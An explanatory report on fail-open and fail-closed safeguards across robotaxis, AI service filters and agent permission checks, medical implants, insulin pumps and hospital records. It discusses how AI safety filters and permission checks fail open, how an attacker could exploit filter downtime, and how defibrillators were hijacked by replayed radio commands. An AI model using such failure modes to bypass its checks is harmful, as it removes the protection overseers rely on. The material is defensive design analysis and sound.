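A fleet of driverless cars can stop without any outside emergency. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops and that minor collisions followed. Police said nobody was hurt. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles,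 according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

Cars that share software and a control centre fail together, for the same reason that two identical safety controllers do. Stopping as a precaution therefore also creates a security problem, since anyone who can create the condition that makes one car stop may be able to stop the whole fleet.

Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. As a result, cars will sometimes cross without human confirmation where they would previously have stopped. KQED reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If caution accounts for part of that difference, making the cars less cautious could make them less safe. A company could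 instead limit how many cars may wait for help in one district. Once the limit was reached, other cars would take a different route or park before reaching a junction without working lights.

### Checks that fail in AI services

An AI service often has a filter that screens requests for misuse. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, may have a permission check that decides whether each action is allowed. If either safeguard crashes or times out, the surrounding program has to let the request or action through or block it.

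Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied how programs handle the replies they get from language models. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. For each place, they used four AI agents that worked separately:

1. One described what the call had to achieve, without copying the checks in the code.
2. Another read only that description and listed the constraints the program ought to enforce.
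3. Another read only the code and listed the constraints it did enforce.
4. The last compared the two lists.

The agent that listed the expected constraints never saw the code, because analysts who read code first tend to miss what it leaves out. Human reviewers checked every step, either in full or on a sample.

The programs failed to satisfy 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints, usually because they checked a property only in some cases. In 130 cases, which Weng and colleagues call conflicting verdicts, the code allowed exactly what the constraint forbade. Fail-open handling, in which the program replaced a failed reply with a default or passed the failure on as a normal result, accounted for 57 of these. That is 44% of the conflicting verdicts and about 2% of all expected constraints. Including less severe verdicts, fail-open handling caused 146 gaps across 30 of the 40 systems.

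Developers seem to write code mainly to keep the program running. Weng and colleagues found 479 constraints that handled errors or retried a call, but only 114 that checked whether a reply was on a list of permitted values or within a range.

One fail-open check can also disable the checks behind it. In one coding assistant, an optional permission check turned its own errors into ordinary approvals. Two later guards would have refused the action if they had received an error, but they never received one.

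However, fail-open handling rarely exposed these systems to attack. Weng and colleagues traced which gaps could let an attacker's input or a model's own mistake cause harm. Enforcing the missing constraint would have narrowed the route to harm for only one of the 146 fail-open gaps, and would not have closed it completely. Their screening excluded gaps that only made a run fail or lowered its quality, and open-source agents may differ from a large commercial chatbot. They still advise developers to fail closed on every path.

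Failing open can look like the better choice in an ordinary outage. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter is down 0.1% of the time. If the service fails open, about one dangerous request goes unfiltered every ten days. If it fails closed, it refuses about 1,000 harmless requests a day. Failing closed is the better choice only if an unfiltered dangerous request does at least 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal.

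This calculation holds only for accidental outages, because someone who can make the filter time out could send every dangerous request during the same 0.1% of downtime.

### Steering to safety instead of refusing

Refusing to act can cause an accident. If a program refuses to give a steering command as a car approaches an obstacle, the car stays on its current course. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

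They borrowed the idea from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Let *ℓ* be the system's distance from failure, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning that it has failed. The value of a state is:

*V* = max over all policies of ( min over all future times of *ℓ* )

A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. The formula finds the closest the system ever comes to failure under each policy, and *V* is the largest of these distances. Failure can still be avoided if *V* is zero or more, and is inevitable if *V* is negative. The guardrail lets the language model choose actions until it proposes one that would lead to a state with a negative value, and then substitutes the best recovery action.

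Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate this value and choose the recovery actions in a driving simulation. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving the road. At each step, the model read a text description of the scene and chose one of three steering commands.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
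| Best alternative without privileged information | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Controller that could see the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |

They also tested a guardrail that could only stop. It had the lowest failure rate when paired with language models that drove the car, but only because stopping ended the simulation before a crash could happen. Its success rate was no higher than the unprotected models'. Adding a recovery policy did not help much, because the guardrail's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. By the time it triggered, the car was often already in a state where no steering could prevent one.

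The results support detecting danger early enough to act on it. They are weaker evidence that recovery is better than braking, because the simulated car had no brake. The guardrail also recognised only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would have failed. Nearly one run in five ended in failure, so the guardrail would need a simpler safeguard as a backup, and designers would still have to decide what happens when the guardrail software itself crashes.

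### Attacks on a system that fails closed

Refusing every request while a filter is down is meant as a precaution, but it lets an attacker shut down the whole service by disabling the filter. The outage would be only a nuisance for a shop's chatbot, though people could die if emergency staff rely on the service.

If a service fails open, an attacker who made the safeguard fail can use it unfiltered, so graded fallback is better. Under graded fallback, the service allows fewer actions as its checks weaken, instead of blocking them all at once. AuthGuard-R does this for robots when its gate refuses ordinary actions but still allows a few emergency ones.

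An AI service could use levels like these:

| What still works | What the service allows |
|---|---|
| Full filter | Everything it normally allows |
| A simpler backup filter | Ordinary questions, but no sensitive topics; the agent can read files but not delete them |
| No filter | Fixed pages that people wrote in advance, such as a crisis line |

An attacker who disables the main filter gets a more limited service, and a person in crisis can still find help. This works only if each fallback level allows less than the level above it. If the backup filter permitted something the full filter refused, attackers would have a reason to trigger the fallback.

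Requests are hard to sort by risk when the filter is down, because a person can disguise a dangerous question as an ordinary one and the backup filter may be easier to fool. An agent's actions are easier to sort because ordinary code can check whether a proposed action reads a file, deletes it or sends money, without using a model to interpret the request.

Government advice for industrial plants is similar. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's output falls below safety or performance limits. It also says that AI systems should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and that operators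 should add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident-response procedures. The advice is voluntary, and operators have to choose the thresholds.

An older control system is a good fallback only if it still works and someone knows how to use it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Operators should therefore practise running the plant without the AI.

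They also warn that false alarms can cause needless downtime or even safety incidents, and advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. A plant that stopped for every alarm would stop needlessly about a hundred times a day, so a milder first response, such as slowing down or switching to the older controller, makes more sense.

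### Evidence that would settle the choice

A company has to compare the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing unchecked. Suppose a crash is 100,000 times as bad as one car stopping for two minutes. A car should then cross a dark junction without confirmation if its chance of crashing is below 1 in 100,000. If each stop does ten times as much harm during a city-wide outage, because the cars block one another and ambulances, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

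Waymo said that its cars crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident, but this does not settle the question. With no crashes in 7,000 crossings, one can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below about 1 in 2,300 crossings. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crossings without a crash, or roughly four outages the size of San Francisco's, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Many of the cars may also have had confirmation before they crossed.

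Waymo could learn more by tracking how often its remote workers reject a car's plan. If they hardly ever do, the check adds little and the cars can do without it in an outage. If they reject one plan in 50, the check is worth keeping, and the company needs more staff or a better way to get waiting cars off the road. Regulators would also need to know where each stop happened, how long it lasted, and whether it delayed an emergency vehicle.

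Operators of AI services could measure both kinds of harm more directly. If the service failed open during an outage, they could run the unfiltered requests through the repaired filter and count how many it would have blocked. If it failed closed, they could count the refused requests and check how many came from customers with no other source of help, such as hospitals. Counts from accidental outages would still understate the harm when someone disables the filter on purpose. To estimate that, a company could have its own testers take the filter down without warning and see how much they can get from the service before staff restore it.

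## Who may take control of a driverless vehicle in an emergency

When a driverless car stops in front of an ambulance, a police officer or firefighter may have only seconds to get it out of the way. A control that works for anyone who reaches it is the quickest, but a thief can use it too. Requiring proof of identity first keeps the thief out, but it may also lock out a paramedic who has left a badge in the ambulance.

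An ordinary car mostly avoids this conflict because its driver can hear a siren, look at the person shouting and decide whether to obey. A driverless car needs a substitute for that judgement. California has specified in some detail what the substitute must be able to do, but in much less detail how it should tell a firefighter from an impostor.

### Section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code

California's legislature created this section of state law in 2024, after complaints from public safety officials in San Francisco, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The text, which FindLaw publishes, applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board and gives officials several ways to control a car.

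The company must run a free emergency telephone line whenever one of its cars is on a public road. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Only the operator can check who is calling, and the section does not specify how. Because a dispatcher may be miles from the car, the operator may have only a voice and a phone number to go on, and a caller can fake both.

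**Voice device.** Each car needs a two-way voice link that connects a nearby official to a remote operator, again within 30 seconds and with the same powers. Here the operator could look through the car's cameras for a fire engine or a uniform, but the section does not require it. A uniform is weak evidence, though a fire engine with its lights on is hard to fake.

If a driverless car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to that system and train them to use it. Access could mean a key, a code or a switch that the remote operator unlocks, so the company decides whether anyone checks the user's identity. The requirement covers only police and firefighters, so an ambulance crew outside the fire service would have to go through the remote operator.

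An official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" telling its cars to leave or avoid a location. The company has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet. The official can use any "commonly available communication methods", which would seem to include ordinary email, and can identify the place by street address, junction or coordinates.

The section defines emergency response officials loosely, to include, but not be limited to, dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The closest it comes to an identity check is a set-up step for the area messages. Once an official gives notice of wanting to send them, the company must supply all the information needed to begin within 30 business days. The company could use that time to register the agency's phone numbers and agree on a code, but no clause requires the official to prove anything.

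Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the rules on the voice device and the override, unless they carry passengers. Under the section, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether to set requirements for these trucks.

### The 2026 regulations and the later penalties

The DMV adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 to put these duties into practice. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose cars enter or stay in a closed area may have its permit restricted or suspended. The restrictions can limit the size of its fleet or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

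An earlier, stricter draft banned driverless cars from a closed area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The January 2026 text shows that this wording was dropped (California DMV, 2026). According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters thought the draft went beyond the statute. Under the adopted version, the company directs its fleet to stay away for the period given in the message, and an official can extend that period.

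The change also limits what an impostor could do. Under the dropped wording, a forged message would have closed an area until somebody reopened it, and the agency named in the message would not have known about the closure. A forged closure now expires on its own, although section 38751 does not limit the period an impostor could request.

The regulations also require remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, follow first responders' instructions and help them use an override, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Remote staff need a valid driving licence, but the DMV told the committee that it can be foreign. Remote staff in another country may therefore have to judge whether a person on a street in Los Angeles is a police officer.

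Companies must also give responders a more detailed interaction plan, which covers how to approach the car, immobilise it, disconnect its power and move it. The committee's list of what goes into a plan does not include how responders identify themselves.

An identity check fits most naturally in the safety case that a company must now submit for a permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence on cybersecurity alongside functional safety, and the DMV may consult outside experts. A reviewer could ask a company to show what happens when a tester calls the emergency line posing as a dispatcher. Part of the scheme could still conflict with federal law. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the requirement for a voice device may intrude on vehicle design, which the federal government regulates.

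Penalties for obstruction are growing. Officers can already issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the Assembly committee points out that the notice has no specified penalty. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company and that keeping a public score might work as well.

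A later California law, SB 1246, allows local penalties when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in July 2028 and also calls for local incident technicians and remote drivers based in the United States.

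These rules encourage companies to obey. A company that refuses a genuine officer risks a fine or the loss of its permit, while neither section 38751 nor the obstruction penalty punishes it for obeying an impostor. It may still be liable under other law, for instance if a passenger sues. But an impostor can exploit the pressure on the operator, who has 30 seconds to answer and will probably give way to an angry caller.

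### Cars that responders had to move

In March 2026, a police officer in Austin got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way of an ambulance, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). In late May, another Waymo car partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local reports cited in CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and the Assembly committee records that the mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive personally.

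On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It planned to meet developers by the end of the month. Stumpf reports in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* that the agency threatened to use its enforcement powers.

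The letter is good evidence that the problem recurs, because the regulator that signed it has access to crash reports and police testimony. But CNA notes that the letter named no companies or specific incidents, so it is poor evidence of how often the problem occurs. The Assembly committee found that California's DMV knew of stuck cars only through social media and news reports, so the state could not have supplied a count either. Companies must now report each stuck car, including how long it stood, what they tried before somebody moved it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

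EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas also has new regulations, which will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

NHTSA's framing suggests a way to avoid the dispute. If a car recognised an ambulance and pulled aside by itself, nobody would have to take control of it or prove their identity. This is the best outcome for the cases the car handles well. But a car that gives way to flashing lights, flares and cones will do so for anyone who has them, so it would still need to check whether the person using them is authorised to.

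The officer in Austin could move the car because it had a steering wheel. A federal plan would allow cars without brake pedals or levers, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* raises the question of how responders would override one. Section 38751 would not help responders much, because its override clause applies only to cars that have an override. In a car without one, only the remote operator can move it.

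### Evidence of misuse

There is much less public evidence about impostors and thieves. The Assembly committee's paper records one kind of deliberate interference, in which activists in California immobilised driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. It mentions no forged requests, thefts through an override or hijacked remote commands.

That is weak evidence that such things do not happen. The paper was not a study of crime, and the reports on stuck cars, as the committee describes them, do not record whether a request turned out to be false. Section 38751 has been in force only since July, so impostors have had little time to try it.

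These methods have worked outside the robotaxi business. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023 trains in Poland stopped in response to an emergency signal that anyone with a radio could imitate. The closest parallel to a call to a remote operator is a request for customer data. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers making emergency requests. Those companies had trained staff and written procedures, and presumably had more than 30 seconds to decide.

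A company can't calculate from this how many false requests to expect, so it does better to limit how much someone can do with one.

### A handle, a credential or a remote human

Designers have three basic ways of deciding who gets control.

| Design | How it fails a responder | What it lets an impostor do |
|---|---|---|
| An open handle that works for anybody | Nobody is near the car, or the person there cannot work it | Drive off with the car, perhaps with a passenger inside |
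| A credential that only responders carry | The card is lost, out of date or from another state | Use a stolen card until somebody cancels it |
| A remote human who decides | The line is busy or the mobile network is down | Talk the operator into it |

The open handle is the most reliable option in a disaster because it needs no network and no staff. But it also makes the car easier to steal, and nobody learns who used it unless the car keeps a record.

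A credential can be almost as fast as a handle. A workable version might run like this:

1. At the start of a shift, the police or fire department loads each officer's card with a certificate that expires when the shift ends.
2. The officer holds the card to the car, and the car sends it a random number.
3. The card signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The car checks the signature and the certificate against a list of agencies stored on board, without needing a network.

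Since the number is different every time, a thief can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. People also lose cards, but the certificate expires quickly, so a thief can use a lost card for only a few hours. Suppose 50,000 officers carry a card and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of losing it to somebody who would misuse it. The state should expect about five such losses a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If all the officers shared a single code instead, anyone who obtained it could open every car in the state, and after a leak the agencies would have to send 50,000 people a new one.

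Credentials are hard to administer because every department has to issue them and every driverless-car company has to accept them, including cards from crews who have driven in from another state to fight a wildfire. A volunteer fire department with twelve members may never join the scheme but would still need a way to move a car.

A remote human operator can handle cases that nobody planned for, such as the volunteer crew, and can refuse a request that makes no sense. California's section 38751 relies on this design more than any other. It fails when many cars stall at once, as they did in San Francisco, and it depends on one operator not being fooled by a confident liar. The operator could hang up and call the agency back on a number registered in advance, which would stop most impostors, but this might take a minute, a long time for a patient in an ambulance.

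### Matching the check to the command

The three designs seem to conflict less if each command has its own check. The stop command hardly needs one. Anyone can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it or, as the activists found, by using a traffic cone, so requiring a password would inconvenience firefighters and provide almost no protection against attackers.

Moving a car a short distance carries little risk if the remote operator keeps control. An impostor gains very little when the operator moves a car 20 metres at walking pace while watching the cameras for anyone in the way. The operator should therefore move the car for anyone with a plausible reason, including a bystander, without asking who they are.

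Handing over manual control of the car justifies requiring a credential, because the person who gets control can drive away. Responders without a credential can go through the remote operator instead. A passenger on board calls for even more caution, because stealing the car would also mean kidnapping the passenger.

Area-clearing messages affect the most cars at once, but a mistake is easy to reverse. The company could obey the message within the two minutes while calling the agency back to check it. If the agency denies sending it, the company lifts the closure, and the impostor has cleared a street for a few minutes. This would work poorly for a command that hands over control of cars, because the harm would be done before the company could check.

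The hardest remaining case is a stalled car with no steering wheel in a place with no signal. A remote operator cannot connect to it, and a responder with a valid credential has no manual controls to unlock. Regulators who allow cars without manual controls could require a physical means of moving them, such as a socket for a hand controller that works only with a responder's card and only at walking pace.

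Companies could test most of this cheaply by having staff pose as police officers on the emergency line and by running timed drills in which real crews try to move a car. If operators turn away all of 30 impostors, the company can be 95% confident only that they would comply with an impostor less than about 10% of the time. Getting that figure down to 1% would take about 300 trials with no failures. The DMV could help by having its reports on stuck cars record whether the company refused or delayed a genuine responder and whether any request turned out to be false.

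## Emergency access to medical devices and patient records

An implantable defibrillator is a small computer under the skin near the collarbone that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Doctors read it and change its settings by radio, using an external device called a programmer. If a patient collapses far from home, a hospital that has never treated them may need to do this immediately. But if the implant accepts commands from any programmer, an attacker can also read it and change its settings.

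Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested on a laboratory bench one model of implantable defibrillator that went on sale in the United States in 2003. They recorded the signals between the defibrillator and a commercial programmer, then replayed them from a general-purpose radio. The defibrillator sent back the patient's name and diagnosis unencrypted. Replayed commands switched off all the treatments the team had enabled. The most dangerous replay copied a test in which doctors deliberately disturb the heartbeat with a shock to see whether a new implant corrects it. At least three of 30 attempts delivered the shock, and the replay worked even with the automatic treatments switched off, when the implant would not have corrected the rhythm.

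The team attacked only from a few centimetres away. They knew of no patient harmed by an attack on an implant. Their results show that this model had no effective protection against unauthorized access, but do not indicate how often anyone would attempt it. They also noted that newer implants use a longer-range radio band, partly so that a home monitor can collect data while the patient sleeps.

A lock that accepts only the patient's own clinic would stop these attacks, but it could also stop the strange hospital.

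### Ways to open an implant in an emergency

One solution is to put a shared secret in every programmer. In Halperin and colleagues' version, each implant has a serial number *I* and its own key, *K* = *f*(*K*ₘ, *I*). Here *K*ₘ is a master key stored in the programmers, and *f* is a function whose output nobody can predict without the master key. The exchange takes four steps:

1. The programmer asks for access.
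2. The implant replies with its serial number and a random number.
3. The programmer works out *K* from the serial number, encrypts the random number with it and sends back the result.
4. The implant does the same calculation and opens if the results match.

This scheme needs no network, so an ambulance crew with a device programmer could use it in a remote village. But a thief who extracts the master key from one programmer can open every implant of that type. If there are 20,000 programmers and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of losing its key this way, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 86%. Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their scheme cannot revoke a leaked key.

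The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, now warns manufacturers about this weakness. According to its current, mostly non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), an attacker who fully compromises one device should not be able to obtain the keys of others.

**A key carried by the patient** limits the damage from theft, because a stolen card or bracelet opens only one implant. But patients lose cards, and ambulance crews leave wallets behind. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 patients a year need urgent changes to an implant at an unfamiliar hospital, the card is missing in 10% of cases, and 2% of those patients die because of the delay. The lock would then cause ten deaths a year, so on deaths alone it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten killings a year. The number of attacks is the hardest figure to estimate, and the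 FDA tells manufacturers that they cannot work out the likelihood of a security incident from historical data.

A lost card is also harder to cancel for an implant than for a database. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes a card that gives access to medical records and that the issuer could cancel remotely if it were lost, as banks do. An implant with no network connection would keep accepting the lost card until a clinic updated the implant.

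An implant can allow emergency access at touching distance without a card. It generates a random key and sends it through the body as sound, which a programming device picks up with a microphone held against the skin. In Halperin and colleagues' prototype, sending a 128-bit key took 0.4 seconds. The sound measured 75 decibels through a human hand but was too faint for their meter to register without skin contact. Any hospital with a suitable programming device could use this method on an unconscious patient.

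The trade-off is that this design does not protect patients from anybody who can touch them, such as a violent partner. The team also warned that an eavesdropper might pick up the sound with special equipment, or detect radio emissions from the components that produce it. The implant itself has to enforce the distance. Programmers for the tested model contained a magnet that doctors held near the chest, but the magnet did not work as a distance check, because the replayed commands worked without one.

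**An external guard** worn by the patient can block strangers' access to an implant that is otherwise open to everyone. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) proposes such a device, called a Cloaker. In an emergency, staff remove the Cloaker to gain access, so the arrangement is fail-open. The implant is also left open if the Cloaker's battery runs out or the patient forgets to wear it, and an attacker might get the same result by jamming the radio link between the two devices.

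Halperin and colleagues also built an alarm that sounds when someone contacts the implant by radio. To imitate a patient's chest, they placed the prototype on minced beef under a centimetre of bacon, and they could easily hear it from a metre away. The alarm cannot stop an attack and is little use to an unconscious patient, but it does not delay doctors.

Some protections do not hinder emergency care. Halperin and colleagues argue that the implant should refuse to run the test shock unless its treatments are switched on. The device programmer they used already had safeguards against accidentally running the test with treatments off, but an attacker with a different radio could bypass them. Manufacturers could also put the test behind a strict login, since an emergency doctor has no reason to run it. Reading the implant could require only physical contact. Access requirements can vary by command,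 as they can for driverless vehicles.

### Insulin pumps that choose the dose

An automated insulin delivery system replaces some of a patient's dosing decisions. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Some algorithms also adapt to the wearer's recent needs, so a doctor who has never met the patient cannot predict the next dose from the system's settings alone.

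Too much insulin can make somebody unconscious within hours. Too little is also dangerous, but usually takes longer to cause a crisis, so stopping the pump is a reasonable emergency action for a short time. These differences suggest who should be able to override the algorithm:

| Action | Who may need to do it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatic dosing | Anyone with the patient | A button on the pump, with an alarm until somebody restarts it or gives insulin another way |
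| Give an extra dose within a limit | The patient or a carer | A short code |
| Raise the limit or change how the algorithm adapts | The patient's clinic | A clinician's login and a button on the pump |
| Replace the algorithm | The manufacturer | A digital signature on the update |

The FDA's guidance supports the division between the second and third rows. The FDA advises that someone who steals a patient's login should not gain powers reserved for clinicians, such as changing medication doses. People with diabetes choose doses at every meal, so for a pump it is sensible to reserve the dose limit for clinicians instead. Where a command could cause harm, the FDA also recommends requiring an additional physical action, such as pressing a switch, in case an attacker has obtained the cryptographic keys.

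Staff at a hospital that has not treated the patient before can manage without a login if the insulin pump is outside the body, because they can disconnect the tube and give insulin through a drip. They must remember to disconnect it. If they inject insulin and leave the pump running, the algorithm may not account for the injection and may add more. Staff cannot physically override a defibrillator under the skin in this way.

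The connection between the sensor and the pump needs stronger protection. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the patient is at the target of 110. A forged reading of 260 would lead a simple algorithm to give (260 − 110) ÷ 50 = 3 units, enough to lower glucose by 150, more than the patient has. The FDA advises manufacturers to check that incoming data fall within safe limits, but 260 is a plausible reading and would pass. The agency therefore also recommends verifying that data come from the genuine sensor, and gives the connection between sensor and pump as an example.

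The pump then needs a rule for readings it cannot verify. It could use them anyway, stop delivering insulin, or return to a steady rate that the clinic set in advance. The steady rate is usually best, because the patient still gets insulin and a forger has no control over the dose. A cap on automatic doses would also help. If the pump could give only one unit in response to the forged reading, glucose would fall to about 60, which is low but much less dangerous. The cap protects equally well against algorithm errors, so safety and security engineers both have reason to want it.

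Losing the cloud connection should matter less if the dosing algorithm runs on the pump or another device the patient carries. The FDA asks manufacturers to specify how well each component works alone when it loses its connections, including for long periods. It also recommends that the device itself check logins. A clinician could then log in during a network failure, but the pump might also accept an account that the hospital had cancelled.

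The FDA leaves manufacturers to decide what happens when a login fails. It recommends that devices "deny by default" and states no exception for emergencies, but it also tells manufacturers to ensure that a security control does not create a new safety risk. The earlier 2014 guidance was more direct, telling manufacturers not to unreasonably hinder access to devices meant for emergencies, according to Health Data Management's *FDA Guidance Targets Medical Device Security*. When a caller to an FDA (2014) webinar objected that passwords make a device less available, an official replied that passwords might suit some uses and not others. A manufacturer could settle the question for its own device by switching off the network and timing staff from an unfamiliar hospital as they try to read and stop the device.

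### Break-glass access to patient records

Hospitals have a well-established way of handling the same conflict in their record systems. Normally, staff can open only the records of patients they are treating. Break-glass access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets them past this check in an emergency:

1. The system refuses a doctor who has no recorded connection to the patient, and offers an emergency option.
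2. The doctor claims an emergency and gives a reason.
3. The record opens immediately.
4. The system logs who opened it, when and why.
5. Somebody later reviews whether the reason was genuine.

The system checks a doctor's identity before opening the record and checks afterwards whether the doctor needed access. This suits hospitals because doctors can be identified and can lose their jobs or licences for misusing access. It also removes an excuse for borrowing a colleague's login. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* notes that people frequently share passwords with co-workers. When they do, the log can't show who actually opened the record.

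Staff appear to use emergency access worryingly often. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study of "self-authorisation", another name for this kind of access. Staff had used it to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and the 12,298 people who did so made up about 45% of the system's users.

The figures do not separate emergencies from other uses, and many of the staff may have been treating the patients, so the figures cannot be used to measure snooping. But it is hard to believe that half the patients had an emergency in which the normal permissions failed. More probably, the permissions were too narrow for the way patients move between wards, so staff routinely overrode them. When this is common practice, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the fact that someone claimed an emergency.

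Routine use of overrides also makes them too numerous to review thoroughly. Reviewing 50,000 overrides at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. If one in 1,000 was improper, checking a random 1% would have only about a 40% chance of catching any of the 50 improper ones.

Real emergencies might produce a manageable number of overrides to review. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* cites research in which emergency doctors tried to obtain patients' earlier records in only 10% of cases, although they believed the records would help. At that rate, a department with 200 patients a day would make about 7,300 requests a year. Even if every request needed an override, one reviewer could check them all in about 600 hours, at five minutes each.

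Software can help by picking out suspicious cases. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 staff in the first seven months of 2018 for opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them a warning the same night. These were not break-glass claims, and nobody knows how many cases the system missed, but the warnings show that a hospital can check access within hours, while staff still remember their reasons.

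Some hospitals may use machine learning to detect misuse of emergency access. According to the paper that cites the Norwegian figures, a detector works poorly if its baseline for normal behaviour is inaccurate, and one way to set the baseline is to compare staff with similar colleagues. Where nearly half the staff use the emergency option, such a detector would probably learn that overriding is normal. Hospitals should therefore fix the permissions first, for example by giving the emergency department access automatically when a patient is admitted.

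Hospitals can check whether emergency overrides reflect misuse or overly narrow permissions by comparing each override with appointments, admissions and ambulance calls around the same time. If nearly all the overrides match, the permissions are too narrow. Overrides that do not match should be investigated, though some may have no match only because somebody telephoned for advice.

Granting emergency access first and reviewing it afterward works less well for devices than for records. A hospital cannot undo a disclosure of records, but it can use the review to identify and punish the employee responsible. Someone who reprograms a defibrillator with a home-made radio leaves no record of their identity, and the patient may die before any review takes place.

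## Showing users how confident a model is

A hospital can let a model read routine scans and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, but only if the model produces a confidence score, a number for how likely each reading is to be right. If the score is below a threshold, software hands the case to a person, declines to answer or raises an alarm. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driverless car that should rely on its other sensors to decide whether to brake when its camera network is unsure whether something is in the road.

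Anyone who wants to copy the model can use the same number, because a score contains much more information than a bare answer.

### Calibration

A threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases scored 0.9, about nine in ten are right. If *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* the true one and *P̂* the score, perfect calibration means that

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1.

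Suppose a hospital has its staff decide every case the model scores below 0.95 and leaves the rest to the model. If the scores are calibrated, the hospital should expect errors in at most 5% of the model's cases. If the model is right in only 85% of them, it makes at least three times as many errors, but staff still see scores of 0.95 or higher.

Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were often overconfident. A five-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. One probable reason is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and further training can then still lower the training loss by making the network more confident in those classifications.

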